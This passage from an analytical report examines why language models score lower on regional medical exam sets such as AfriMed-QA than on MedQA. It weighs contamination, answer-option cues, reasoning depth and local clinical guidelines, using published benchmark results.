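Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they couldn't.

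The rate of one in four may overstate how much was memorized, because answer options can reveal the question. In the earlier invented question about Graves' disease, all four options are causes of an overactive thyroid. A medical student who saw only those options could guess the question, and the judge might well accept the guess.

Most accepted reconstructions seem to be ones a model could infer from the options and textbook knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of them in two independent runs and rated 107 this way both times. In both runs, it also rated another 10 as not testing the same thing as the original question. It never found a distinctive detail, such as an unusual lab value, that only memory could supply. However, the prompt for the reconstructions had told models to write a minimal question without inventing patient details, which weakens this evidence.

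Nananukul and Kejriwal don't report how often models reconstruct questions they can't have seen. If that rate were 25%, the 26% rate for published questions would not be evidence of memory. They mention a control with newly written questions, but they used those questions to check the judge. The judge accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 pairs in which a reconstruction didn't belong to the options, so it is fairly reliable.

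### How many points could memory add?

The reconstruction results still allow a rough estimate. Let r be the share of questions that a model can reconstruct, and d the difference in its accuracy between those questions and the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

> accuracy on the rest + r × d

If the whole difference were due to memory, r × d would be the number of points that memory had added. With the best models' rate and the average difference, this gives

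> 0.26 × 7.4 = 1.9 points

The models with the highest rates have smaller differences than average, so their own figures are lower:

| Model | Reconstructed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Possible inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 1.2 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 1.5 points |
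| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 1.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 1.2 points |

None of the twelve models exceeds 1.8 points. The smallest drop from MedQA to MedBullets was 5.5 points, so inflation of this size would explain less than half of any model's drop.

Even 2 points may overstate the effect of memory, because questions that are easy to answer are probably also easy to reconstruct, which would produce a difference without any memory. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked this by comparing models on the same question. Those that could reconstruct it had 1.07 times the odds of answering it correctly, a difference well within chance. The larger models' advantage doesn't seem to come from memory either. In all six pairs, the larger model was less likely than usual to reconstruct the questions that only it got right.

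Comparing models on the same question can't reveal exposure they all share. If all twelve models had been trained on the same study site, they would all do better on its questions, and those questions would just look easy.

The 2-point figure is an upper limit only for the kind of memory that the reconstruction test picks up. A model may be unable to reconstruct a question from its options but still recognise the case when it sees the full text. This would also inflate its accuracy on the questions it couldn't reconstruct, so the true total could exceed 2 points.

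The results for MedBullets are harder to interpret. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 29.4% of MedBullets questions and 30.3% of MedQA questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna reconstructed 28.1% and 29.1%. Perhaps both sets have leaked about equally. MedBullets would then not be an unseen test for these models, but leakage would inflate both scores and largely cancel out of the gap between them, so contamination would be a poor explanation for the MedBullets drop. Or perhaps the reconstruction test mostly measures how guessable the questions are, in which case it is weak evidence of memorization in either set and neither supports contamination as an explanation for the drop nor rules it out.

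### Scores on questions from after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a question written after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. Comparing scores on questions written before and after the cutoff also detects partial memorisation, which the other tests miss. This comparison is difficult because the later questions have to be otherwise similar to the earlier ones.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases from English and Chinese online medical communities, all from January 2023 or later. Models wrote free-text answers, and a grading model scored them against criteria taken from doctors' replies. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff than on the full set, and the largest drop was 4.0 points.

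The full set includes the later cases, so these drops understate the difference between earlier and later ones. If a share s of the cases came after the cutoff, then

> earlier score − later score = drop / (1 − s)

With half the cases after the cutoff, a 4-point drop would mean a difference of 8 points between earlier and later cases.

Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination and outdated knowledge. But the fact that 32 of 38 models dropped is less convincing than it seems, because they all answered cases from the same collection. If the more recent cases happened to be harder, nearly every model would score lower on them, even if none had memorised the older ones.

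Six models also answered cases from January 2026 with access to medical literature. Without it, all six had scored lower on these cases than on the full set, and all improved with it. Qwen3-14B scored 15.5% on the full set and 8.7% on the January cases, and the literature raised its January score to 15.5%. GPT-5.2's January score rose much less, from 36.8% to 37.2%. Outdated knowledge may therefore explain part of the drop, at least for some models. It's hard to say how much, because there are no scores with the literature on older cases, where it might have helped just as much.

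The Polish exams make a fairer comparison because the older and newer questions come from the same exams. Lasik and colleagues compared scores on the English versions across years and found no consistent fall on recent editions. Each edition has 200 questions, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 points. A large effect of memory would probably have shown up, but an effect of 2 points would not. GPT-4o's high score on Brazil's 2026 exam is also evidence against a large effect.

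Developers sometimes test for contamination with newly written questions. The model in *MedAgent-R1* scored 73.0% on 100 questions that doctors wrote after its data collection ended, against an average of 75.1% on the standard benchmarks. *MedAgent-R1* says this rules out inflation from memorisation. But with 100 questions, the margin of error is almost 9 points either way. The new questions also covered guideline updates from 2025, which may make them harder or easier than the old ones.

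Together, the tests make it plausible that contamination explains a point or two of GPT-4o's almost 9-point gap on AfriMed-QA. None of them comes close to supporting the 43% needed to explain the whole gap. GPT-4o didn't take the reconstruction test, so this conclusion relies on results from its predecessor and newer models.

### AfriMed-QA is getting older too

The African questions were new when Olatunji and colleagues first tested models on them, so contamination could raise mainly the MedQA score. The questions and answers are now public, so any developer can train on them, and contamination could raise the African score too.

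Google trained MedGemma on 1,003 AfriMed-QA questions, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*. The larger model also drew examples from AfriMed-QA, among other sets, for its 200,000 synthetic questions.

This training doesn't seem to have closed the gap. In the *MedPsy* comparison, MedGemma 27B scored 83.3% on MedQA and 73.1% on AfriMed-QA, a gap of 10.2 points. Judging by the share of flagged questions, this version of AfriMed-QA had at least several hundred questions, so the result is more reliable than the 84% Google reported on 25 questions. If the test included any of the 1,003 questions used to train MedGemma, the model's score on new African questions is probably even lower. The "clean" version of the test doesn't rule this out, because it was apparently checked for overlap with MedPsy's training data and not with Google's.

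A smaller gap on AfriMed-QA is therefore ambiguous for newer models, which may have learned more African medicine or may have learned these particular questions. A model from before the release of AfriMed-QA, such as GPT-4o, would make a good baseline. If a 2026 model recognises the original wording of AfriMed-QA questions much more often than GPT-4o does, and both models do equally well on questions that have never been public, the newer model's training data probably included the AfriMed-QA questions.

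## Testing for question format and reasoning depth

A model that has seen neither test may still do better on MedQA because of how its questions are written. Developers train models on a great deal of exam material, much of it American, so a model may have learned tricks that suit licensing questions, such as picking the option that sounds most like a right answer. Alternatively, the regional questions may take more reasoning steps to get from the stem to the answer.

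To test for tricks, researchers change the form of a question and keep the medicine the same. The earlier invented question, about a woman with Graves' disease, shows the main ways of doing this:

| Change | What the model gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the stem | four causes of an overactive thyroid, with no patient | whether the options give the answer away |
| Withhold the options | the patient and the question | whether the model can produce the answer or only recognise it |
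| Replace the right option | "None of these" in place of option A | whether the model can tell that the other three are wrong |
| Ask for every true statement | a list of statements, any number of which may be true | whether the model can judge each statement on its own |

Scores usually fall when the question format changes, but a fall alone doesn't explain the gap between a model's MedQA and regional scores. If the model loses 20 points on both, the gap stays the same. Test-taking tricks help to explain the gap only if the MedQA score falls further than the regional score.

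### Answering from the options alone

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) applied the options-only test to a regional set of 20,785 four-option questions, 5,236 of them set aside for testing. The questions came from 14 years of Iranian exams for entry to specialist training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.4% on the full questions in Persian. Given only the options, it still scored 35.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

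Without seeing the questions, the model scored highest in medical ethics, at 46.8%. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues found that an option mentioning informed consent or patient autonomy is often right, and one that proposes withholding information from the patient is usually wrong. They suggest that the model recognises the vocabulary of ethics without reasoning about ethics. But a doctor who saw only those options would probably beat 25% too, for legitimate reasons. No doctor took the options-only test, so we can't say how much of the extra 10.6 points comes from test-taking tricks.

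We can estimate how much such clues might add to a gap. A model needs clues only on questions it can't otherwise answer. After the correction for guessing, GPT-4o knew about 73.7% of the AfriMed-QA answers. Suppose it knew the same share of MedQA, that AfriMed-QA's options contain no clues, and that GPT-4o can get a share o of MedQA's questions right from the options alone. Its MedQA score would then be

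> 73.7 + 26.3 × o

For the MedQA score to reach its actual value of 88.1%, o would have to be about 55%. With the Iranian figure of 35.6%, the score would be 83.1%, only 2.8 points higher than with pure guessing. If AfriMed-QA's options also contain clues, the effect on the gap is even smaller. Clues in the options could therefore plausibly explain 2 or 3 points of the 8.9-point gap, but probably not most of it.

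### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

Another way to separate test-taking from knowledge is to ask about a fictional organ, since models can't already know about it. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) had a physician invent a gland called the Glianorex and describe its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in total. The researchers then tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the questions in English and French, without showing them the textbooks.

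The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions each scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing. They said the questions relied on invented terms and that they had mostly guessed.

Griot and colleagues looked more closely at one model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% from the options alone. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference. In its written reasoning, it sometimes used a test-taking trick, choosing an option because very specific answers are often right in exams. At other times it assumed that the invented disease would behave like a real autoimmune disease, which is a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar illness.

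The main weakness of this experiment is that language models wrote the questions. A model may be good at recognising how another model phrases a right answer, which would make the test easier for models than for physicians. The physicians rated the questions' quality at almost 7 out of 7, but this doesn't rule out such clues. Human examiners may well leave fewer clues, so the 64% shouldn't be read as the score a model could get on MedQA without knowing any medicine.

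Two small medical models whose training included multiple-choice questions scored higher than the general model they were built from on the English version of the test, but not on the French version. Neither could have learned anything about the Glianorex, so the result suggests that practice with exam questions teaches some test-taking skill, which may not carry over to another language. That skill could inflate MedQA scores and help explain a gap, since several medical models train on MedQA's own training questions.

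Test-taking skill can also make a gap look smaller. If a model can guess the right answers to questions about an imaginary organ, it can probably also guess some right answers about an African guideline that was not in its training data. Its regional score would then overstate its local knowledge.

### Taking the options away

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their twelve main models the questions from MedQA, MedBullets and MedMCQA without the answer options. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free-text answer matched the option marked correct. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost 24 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model in both formats, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%.

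Part of the drop is the loss of lucky guesses. A model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 63.2% on four-option questions, so luck explains about 12 of the 31 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute much of the drop to models using the options to eliminate wrong answers or recognise the right one. That probably explains some of the other 19 points, but there are at least three other possible causes.

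Some questions make little sense without their options. One of the Indian questions asks for the true statement about a baby molar, and a model could give dozens of true statements that don't match the key. Lasik and colleagues avoided this problem in their Polish study by using only questions that can be answered from the text alone. MedGemma 27B, which took both tests, averaged 60.0% on the complete Polish exams in multiple-choice form and 43.3% on these open questions, a drop of about 17 points, compared with 38 in the other study. The comparison is rough because the Polish figures come from different questions and a different judge, but it suggests that the choice of questions matters a lot.

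The models also seem to have reasoned less when they had no options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and 530 without them. MedGemma 27B used about 180 without them, including the question itself, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. Token use fell by the largest proportion for Qwen 3.5 9B and the two versions of MedGemma, which also lost the most points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical models such as MedGemma rely more on the options than general models do. Shorter reasoning could explain the same result, but it can't explain the whole drop in scores, because Qwen 3.7 Plus used only a quarter fewer tokens and still lost 29 points.

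The last possible cause of the drop is that the judge rejected correct answers. A veterinarian checked 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. All 25 rejections in the sample were justified. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 11%, but even that would have lowered the average score by only 5 or 6 points. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop.

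For the gap between tests, what matters is whether MedQA lost more than the other sets. These are the averages for the twelve models:

| Question set | With options | Without options | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |

Scores on MedQA and MedBullets fell by almost the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed, from 10.0 points to 9.7. The gap between MedQA and MedMCQA grew from 11.7 points to 18.6. If the answer options had been helping models mainly on MedQA, both gaps should have shrunk.

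The result is less clear when measured by error rates. Models made 1.8 times as many errors on MedBullets as on MedQA with the answer options, but only 1.2 times as many without them. This is weak evidence that test-taking tricks explain the gap, because error ratios tend to shrink whenever both tests get harder. MedMCQA scores may also have dropped more because more of its questions can't be answered without the options. Still, these results make it unlikely that MedQA's scores are higher because models are especially good at using American answer options.

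The answer options also narrow the gap between larger and smaller models. The larger model from each developer outscored the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them. A hospital that chooses a small model because it almost matches a large one on MedQA may find a bigger difference when staff type in open questions.

### Replacing the right answer

Lasik and colleagues also changed the Polish exam questions in three ways that keep the scoring automatic. Each works on a different type of question:

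- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations, such as "1 and 2" or "all of the above". The altered version drops the combinations, and the model has to name every true statement.
- Others have options like "A and B are correct". The altered version removes these, and the model has to name every correct option.
- In ordinary questions with one right answer, "none of the answers is correct" replaces that answer.

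The best model, Qwen 3.5 122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones. It lost 28 points in English and 31 in Polish, so the language made little difference. Here are its results and those of three other models on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates:

| Model | Every true statement | Every correct option | "None is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
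| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83.5% → 63.0% | 82.1% → 51.2% | 89.0% → 57.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% → 48.6% | 69.8% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 14.1% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 61.5% → 42.8% | 62.4% → 22.2% | 76.8% → 31.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1% → 13.7% | 66.7% → 24.7% | 76.4% → 14.5% |

Naming every true statement is harder partly because a lucky guess is less likely. Guessing scores 20% when there are five combinations to choose from. Without them, it scores 14% with three statements, which allow seven non-empty answers, and 3% with five statements, which allow 31. The combinations also help a test-taker who knows only part of the material. Someone who is sure that statement 3 is false can cross out every combination that includes it, and may be left with only one or two. The altered question removes this help, so the drop in scores probably reflects partial knowledge as well as test-taking tricks.

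Some of the drops look like scoring faults. Gemma 3 12B got 41.3% of the English true-statement questions right but 2.6% of the Polish ones, although its English and Polish scores on the original questions were only about 5 points apart. Lasik and colleagues note that some models produced long, meaningless numbers when the software restricted their output to statement numbers. Very low scores in this part of the study are therefore suspect.

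On the "none is correct" questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.1%, below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five options. A model that didn't know the answers should do about as well as guessing, so this one seems to avoid the "none" option. It may have learned from exam material that such options are usually wrong, as many students do. This habit is risky if a doctor asks the model to choose among several drugs that are all unsuitable.

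By contrast, MediPhi, a small medical model, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish final exam for medical graduates when "none is correct" replaced the right answer. The researchers conclude that it favours that option regardless of the question. The test can't distinguish this habit from knowledge, because "none is correct" is the right answer to every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. A better test would replace a wrong answer instead in half of the questions, so that a model would have to choose "none is correct" only when it was true.

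All three tests also limited most models to answer labels, so these models couldn't work through the options in writing first. Checking that every option is wrong takes more work than finding one that is right. Models that can reason before answering might lose less than 30 points, but the study didn't test this or include the leading commercial models.

### Why the altered questions need a human baseline

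A model's lower score on altered questions is evidence that it relies on test-taking tricks only if the scores of people who know the medicine fall less. Doctors also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, so they would probably score lower too if they had to name every true statement. None of the doctors in the Polish study took the altered exams, and Nananukul and Kejriwal have expert scores only for the multiple-choice versions.

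Altering a question can also make its answer key wrong. In the AfriMed-QA item that offers both "polymyositis" (the key) and "myopathy", replacing "polymyositis" with "none of these" would make "myopathy" a correct answer, but a model that chose it would be marked wrong. Lasik and colleagues picked questions to alter by searching for set phrases, and they acknowledge that this doesn't catch every special case.

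The experts who graded the written answers to open questions in the Polish study could reject any question that was unclear or invalid, and they did so in 167 of 1,200 cases (14%). Some of those questions may have been just as poor in their original form, but removing the answer options probably made others ambiguous.

When models answer in their own words, the judge that grades them adds another kind of error. In the Polish study, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, and it agreed only moderately with the experts on 743 answers (Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It accepted 36% of the answers, while the experts accepted 30%, so the published scores on open questions may be several points too high.

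A review of disagreements between experts and AI judges found two common patterns. Experts marked an answer wrong if it added a medical error to the correct information, but AI judges tended to ignore the addition, which makes scores too high. Experts also accepted sensible answers based on a different reading of the question, but AI judges usually rejected these for not matching the answer key, which makes scores too low. Because these errors can offset each other, the total can look about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

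A fair test would give the original questions to one group of doctors and the altered ones to a similar group, so that nobody sees both versions. The researchers would then compare the two drops. In this invented example, both the model and the doctors do worse after the right option is replaced:

| | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Doctors | 80% | 65% | 15 |

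The doctors' scores fell by 15 points, which is a rough measure of how much harder the questions became. The model lost 15 points more than the doctors did, and this extra drop is better evidence that it relied on the format. To test whether reliance on format explains a gap between MedQA and a regional set, researchers would need to measure the extra drop on both sets.

Answer order is easier to check, because shuffling the options doesn't change the question. Warner and colleagues found that models, particularly small ones and xAI's Grok 4, are sensitive to the order. Running each test several times with the options shuffled would average out this effect without requiring doctors or judges.

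### Labelling recall and reasoning

To test the second explanation, researchers have to sort questions by how much reasoning they require. *MediQAl* uses the language model GPT-4o to label each of its 32,603 French medical exam questions as mainly testing either medical knowledge or medical reasoning. The instructions defined reasoning questions as complicated and requiring a lot of reasoning, and knowledge questions, which the dataset calls "Understanding", as requiring little or none. The method comes from MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions in English.

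A manual check of 858 questions found 72 clear mistakes, an error rate of 8.4%. More seriously, the recall or reasoning label largely follows the type of question. Among the single-answer questions, 83% of those labelled as reasoning begin with a patient case, compared with 19% of those labelled as recall. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the length or subject of the cases as well as the number of reasoning steps.

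Across all models and tasks, accuracy was 5.1 points lower on reasoning questions than on recall questions. The difference was 3.9 points on single-answer multiple choice and 7.5 on open questions. The multiple-choice average includes several small models that scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so the results of stronger models are more informative:

| Model | Recall | Reasoning | Difference |
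|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.8% | 70.6% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 63.8% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 58.7% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.6% | 38.3% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 54.6% | 10.4 |

The first two models reason at length before answering, and their scores drop less on reasoning questions than those of the other three. If reasoning depth were the main cause of a regional gap, we would expect the gap to be smaller for models like these two. All five models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may show even smaller drops.

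These differences are hard to apply to other exams because *MediQAl* kept a multiple-choice question for testing only if three small models all got it wrong. This removed the easy recall and reasoning questions, so the remaining recall questions probably concern obscure facts. The filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model's correct answer to those is marked wrong. On a complete exam, the difference between recall and reasoning scores could be larger or smaller.

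Even so, the French result gives a rough limit on how much depth could explain. If a model scores d points lower on reasoning questions, and the regional set has a larger share of them than MedQA, then

> effect on the gap = d × difference in shares

GPT-4o's accuracy is 10.4 points lower on reasoning questions than on other questions (d). For reasoning depth alone to explain its 8.9-point drop from MedQA to AfriMed-QA, the share of reasoning questions would have to be 85 percentage points higher in AfriMed-QA. However, 8.4% of the question labels are wrong, which makes the measured d too small. Correcting for this would raise d to about 12.5 points and lower the required difference in shares to about 71 percentage points.

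Reasoning depth is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between MedQA and AfriMed-QA scores, because almost all MedQA questions describe a patient. Going by the French labels, about two thirds of questions with a case count as reasoning. Even if every AfriMed-QA question needed reasoning, the shares would differ by only about a third, enough to explain 3 or 4 points. AfriMed-QA probably has more direct factual questions than MedQA, in which case the difference in depth makes the gap look smaller than it is.

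MedMCQA also counts against the depth explanation, because models score lower on it than on MedQA even though it mostly asks for single facts.

### From MedQA to MedXpertQA

Scores can fall sharply on harder questions even when the region stays the same. In tests by Warner and colleagues, models averaged 78.4% on MedQA and about 24% on the harder MedXpertQA. Large open models averaged about 29% on MedXpertQA, and the smallest ones about 15%.

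MedXpertQA's text questions have ten options, so random guessing gets 10% right, compared with 25% on MedQA. Correcting both averages for guessing gives 71% for MedQA and 15% for MedXpertQA. The gap of about 56 points is almost the same as before the correction, so the extra options explain very little of the gap.

Reasoning depth explains only part of the difference. MedXpertQA also covers more specialised medicine, and a question can be hard because it depends on a rare fact. The French results suggest that the reasoning label alone accounts for about 10 points or less for strong models. Most of the 56-point difference therefore probably comes from other kinds of difficulty, although the two datasets differ too much for a precise split.

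The averages also reveal little about how the best current models perform. They cover 61 models, many of them small, and the newest OpenAI model among them is GPT-5.2. A leading model of late 2026 may score far above 24%. More important for a regional comparison, a set of hard questions can produce a gap several times as large as AfriMed-QA's. A regional test built from specialist exams is therefore likely to show a large gap because of question difficulty alone.

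### Comparing two sets at the same depth

The way to remove depth from a gap is to compare recall questions with recall questions and reasoning questions with reasoning questions. The same person or model should label both sets, without knowing which set a question comes from, and clinicians should check a sample from each. In this invented example, the regional set has more recall questions than MedQA:

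| | MedQA accuracy | Regional accuracy | Gap | Share of MedQA | Share of regional set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94% | 86% | 8 | 20% | 70% |
| Reasoning | 88% | 80% | 8 | 80% | 30% |
| Total | 89.2% | 84.2% | 5 | | |

The model scores 5 points lower on the regional set overall, but 8 points lower when questions of the same reasoning depth are compared. The overall gap is smaller because the regional set has a larger share of easier questions. Since the 8-point gap is the same at both depths, reasoning doesn't cause it, and the researchers should look at local knowledge, difficulty or the answer key.

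If the gap between US and regional scores appeared only on reasoning questions, the regional cases might require more steps, or the model might reason badly about unfamiliar settings. Missing facts would better explain a gap that appeared only on recall questions. Errors in the answer key could produce either pattern, depending on which questions they affect.

MedQA probably has enough recall and reasoning questions to compare scores on the two. In the French exams, about a third of the single-answer questions with a patient case count as recall. If MedQA is similar, it has about 400 recall questions, and a score of 90% on them would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The comparison could then detect a gap of 8 points but not one of 2.

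Measuring depth by the number of tokens a model uses would make the comparison partly circular, even though a count might seem more objective than a label. Warner and colleagues found that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, so sorting by length would put many of the model's mistakes in the "deep" group.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind between MedQA and a regional set. *MediQAl* labels its own French questions but not MedQA's. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues did something similar with their Iranian questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort them into clinical and non-clinical and having a specialist check the labels. About 71% of the questions are clinical, and models tended to do better on the non-clinical ones. Asking the large models to reason step by step raised their scores by about 2 points, mostly on clinical questions, so at least some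 of the difficulty of those questions comes from reasoning.

A clinical expert who read GPT-4.1's reasoning on questions it got wrong found problems besides a lack of logic. In some cases, the model had relied on clinical protocols that don't apply in Iran. Labeling questions "clinical" or "reasoning" doesn't separate these two kinds of mistake, so a score gap on those questions could still come from missing local knowledge.

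## Testing for local knowledge and language

A model can miss a question for lack of local knowledge only if the right answer depends on where the patient lives. Several things can make it depend on that:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| How common a disease is | A cough that has lasted a month is more likely to be tuberculosis in Lagos than in Boston |
| Available drugs and tests | The ideal scan may be one that the nearest hospital doesn't have |
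| National guidelines | Countries start screening for the same cancer at different ages |
| How and when patients present | Patients may first see a doctor when a cancer is already advanced, and a rash looks different on dark skin |
| Law | Rules differ on consent and on which infections a doctor has to report |
| Names and units | Acetaminophen in the US is paracetamol in most other countries |

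Differences in drug names probably matter least, because models are trained on many examples of both names. They can still be a clue to where a question came from. AfriMed-QA's sample question about a woman with HIV and muscle weakness mentions acetaminophen, although doctors in Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya say paracetamol.

### One patient, two guidelines

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, is common and well studied, but countries still handle it differently. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) compares a 2020 US guideline with the guideline for German-speaking countries. Both aim to find patients at high risk of a fracture. The US guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator with about ten variables. The German-speaking countries have their own tool, which uses bone density, gender, age and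 about 50 other variables.

An invented question shows how this can change an answer key:

> A 68-year-old woman has low bone density but has never broken a bone. Her doctor is deciding whether she needs drug treatment. What should the doctor use to estimate her risk of a fracture?
>
> A. Bone density alone
> B. Bone density and FRAX
> C. Bone density and the risk tool from the German-speaking countries' guideline
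> D. A second bone scan in five years
>
> Key in the US: B
> Key in Germany: C

A model that picks B in both countries is marked wrong in Germany even though it did not reason badly. The choice of tool could also affect the patient, because the two tools use different facts and might put the same woman on different sides of a treatment threshold.

The question doesn't include the woman's country. Exam questions often leave this out because candidates know which country's exam they are taking, but a model may not have that information. The prompt for the published AfriMed-QA scores didn't mention Africa. If a model treats a question in English as American, it may give the American answer even when it can produce the Ghanaian one. The score would be the same as if the model couldn't produce the Ghanaian answer, but naming the country in the prompt would fix the problem.

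### The evidence in AfriMed-QA

Olatunji and colleagues attribute the gap to local context. Their examples include communities that give the HPV vaccine earlier or later because access is difficult, and cancer patients who seek care much later than patients in Western countries do. They also report that smaller models had trouble with questions about the "most common" diagnosis or "most likely" next step, which often depend on the region. But they give no counts, and on average the strongest models have a wider gap than the weaker ones.

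No label shows which of the 3,910 expert questions have a local answer, so nobody can test the explanation directly on the published scores. Two indirect comparisons are possible, and neither supports the explanation.

One test of local knowledge uses questions that mention an African place, such as a patient who has recently travelled to Uganda. Models large and small did better on these than on the expert questions or on questions with no African place. Olatunji and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but it probably has more to do with who wrote the questions than with geography. Trainees wrote most of the place-name questions, while professors wrote the expert set. A fairer comparison would be between trainees' questions with and without a place name.

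A place name in a question is also a poor sign that it tests local knowledge. In one sample question, the test-taker must pick the disease, "prevalent in Africa", that people catch from tsetse flies. The answer is African trypanosomiasis, or sleeping sickness, which standard textbooks of tropical medicine cover, and it is the only one of the five options that contains the word "African". A question about which malaria drug to give first may depend entirely on a national guideline even if it names no place.

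The second comparison uses ratings by clinicians, who scored answers to multiple-choice questions for correctness from 1 to 5 without knowing which model or person had written them. They also rated how much African expertise each question required. GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.72 over all 1,884 ratings and 4.76 over the 370 in which the clinician saw some need for African expertise. Answers written by people averaged slightly lower on such questions, at 4.59 against 4.63 overall.

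These ratings support only cautious conclusions. "Some need" means any score above 1, so the 370 questions probably include many with only a slight African element. Clinicians also rated some models far more often than others, because answers arrived at different times before the project's deadline. GPT-4o has 1,884 ratings and MedLM, a Google medical model, has 29, so the averages for different models may cover quite different questions.

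A bigger problem is that the ratings hardly track accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 4.66, almost the same as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o scored 23 points higher on the expert questions and 16 points higher on the separate set of 3,000. Perhaps a fluent explanation makes a wrong option look reasonable. If ratings are nearly the same for models 16 points apart in accuracy, they could easily fail to reveal a moderate weakness in African medicine.

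They are more useful for estimating how many questions are local. The 370 ratings are 19.6% of GPT-4o's total. Suppose the expert set has the same share of local questions, and GPT-4o does as well on all the others as on MedQA. Its accuracy on the local questions, x, would then have to satisfy

> 0.196 × x + 0.804 × 88.1 = 79.3

which gives x = 43%. GPT-4o would have to score 45 points lower on local questions than on the rest, and a drop that large would probably show even in these ratings. If half of the expert questions were local, a drop of about 18 points would be enough, which is easier to believe. So the argument turns on what share of the professors' questions have a local answer, and nobody seems to have counted them. Whatever the share, it would have to be much lower in the Kenyan questions, where GPT-4o has almost no gap.

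A separate group of non-clinicians rated the models' answers to questions patients might ask. The answers scored only 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 for reflecting African context, but about 4 or more for relevance. They were evidently generic but not necessarily wrong, since someone who asks which foods to avoid with a stomach ulcer may not need a specifically African answer.

### Whose guidelines do models know?

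Guidelines are the easiest kind of local knowledge to test, because countries publish them. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), Tan, Dai and colleagues collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and had a language model write a conversation for each one in which a doctor applies it.

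Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then did two tasks. In one, they read the whole conversation, picked out the recommendation and named the guideline it came from. In the other, they saw the conversation only up to the point where the doctor applies the recommendation, and wrote the doctor's reply themselves. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Picked out the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the recommended advice |
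|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Most models named guidelines from the UK, the US and the World Health Organization more often than those from elsewhere. GPT-5 was the best at naming guidelines from most regions, but it did not lead on those from mainland China, the home market of DeepSeek and Qwen. Models therefore seem to do best on the guidelines that their training text covers best. None of the nine countries and regions tested is in Africa.

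Knowing a guideline's title is different from knowing what to do, though. The last column is closer to clinical work, but a model got no credit there for sensible advice that left out the one recommendation being tested. A model can also sometimes follow a country's guideline without local knowledge. Tan and colleagues looked at 20 cases involving guidelines that came out after GPT-4o. They found that it could still comply because some recommendations repeated older ones, some were ordinary good practice, and the judge sometimes accepted a loose match.

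Other studies have asked models for advice suited to a particular country. Bui and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which ChatGPT didn't reliably give the right colorectal cancer screening advice for each country. They also describe *Africa Health Check*, in which medical models defaulted to Western treatments on questions about African herbal medicine. The professors' questions in AfriMed-QA probably cover little herbal medicine, so the screening result is more relevant to AfriMed-QA's gap.

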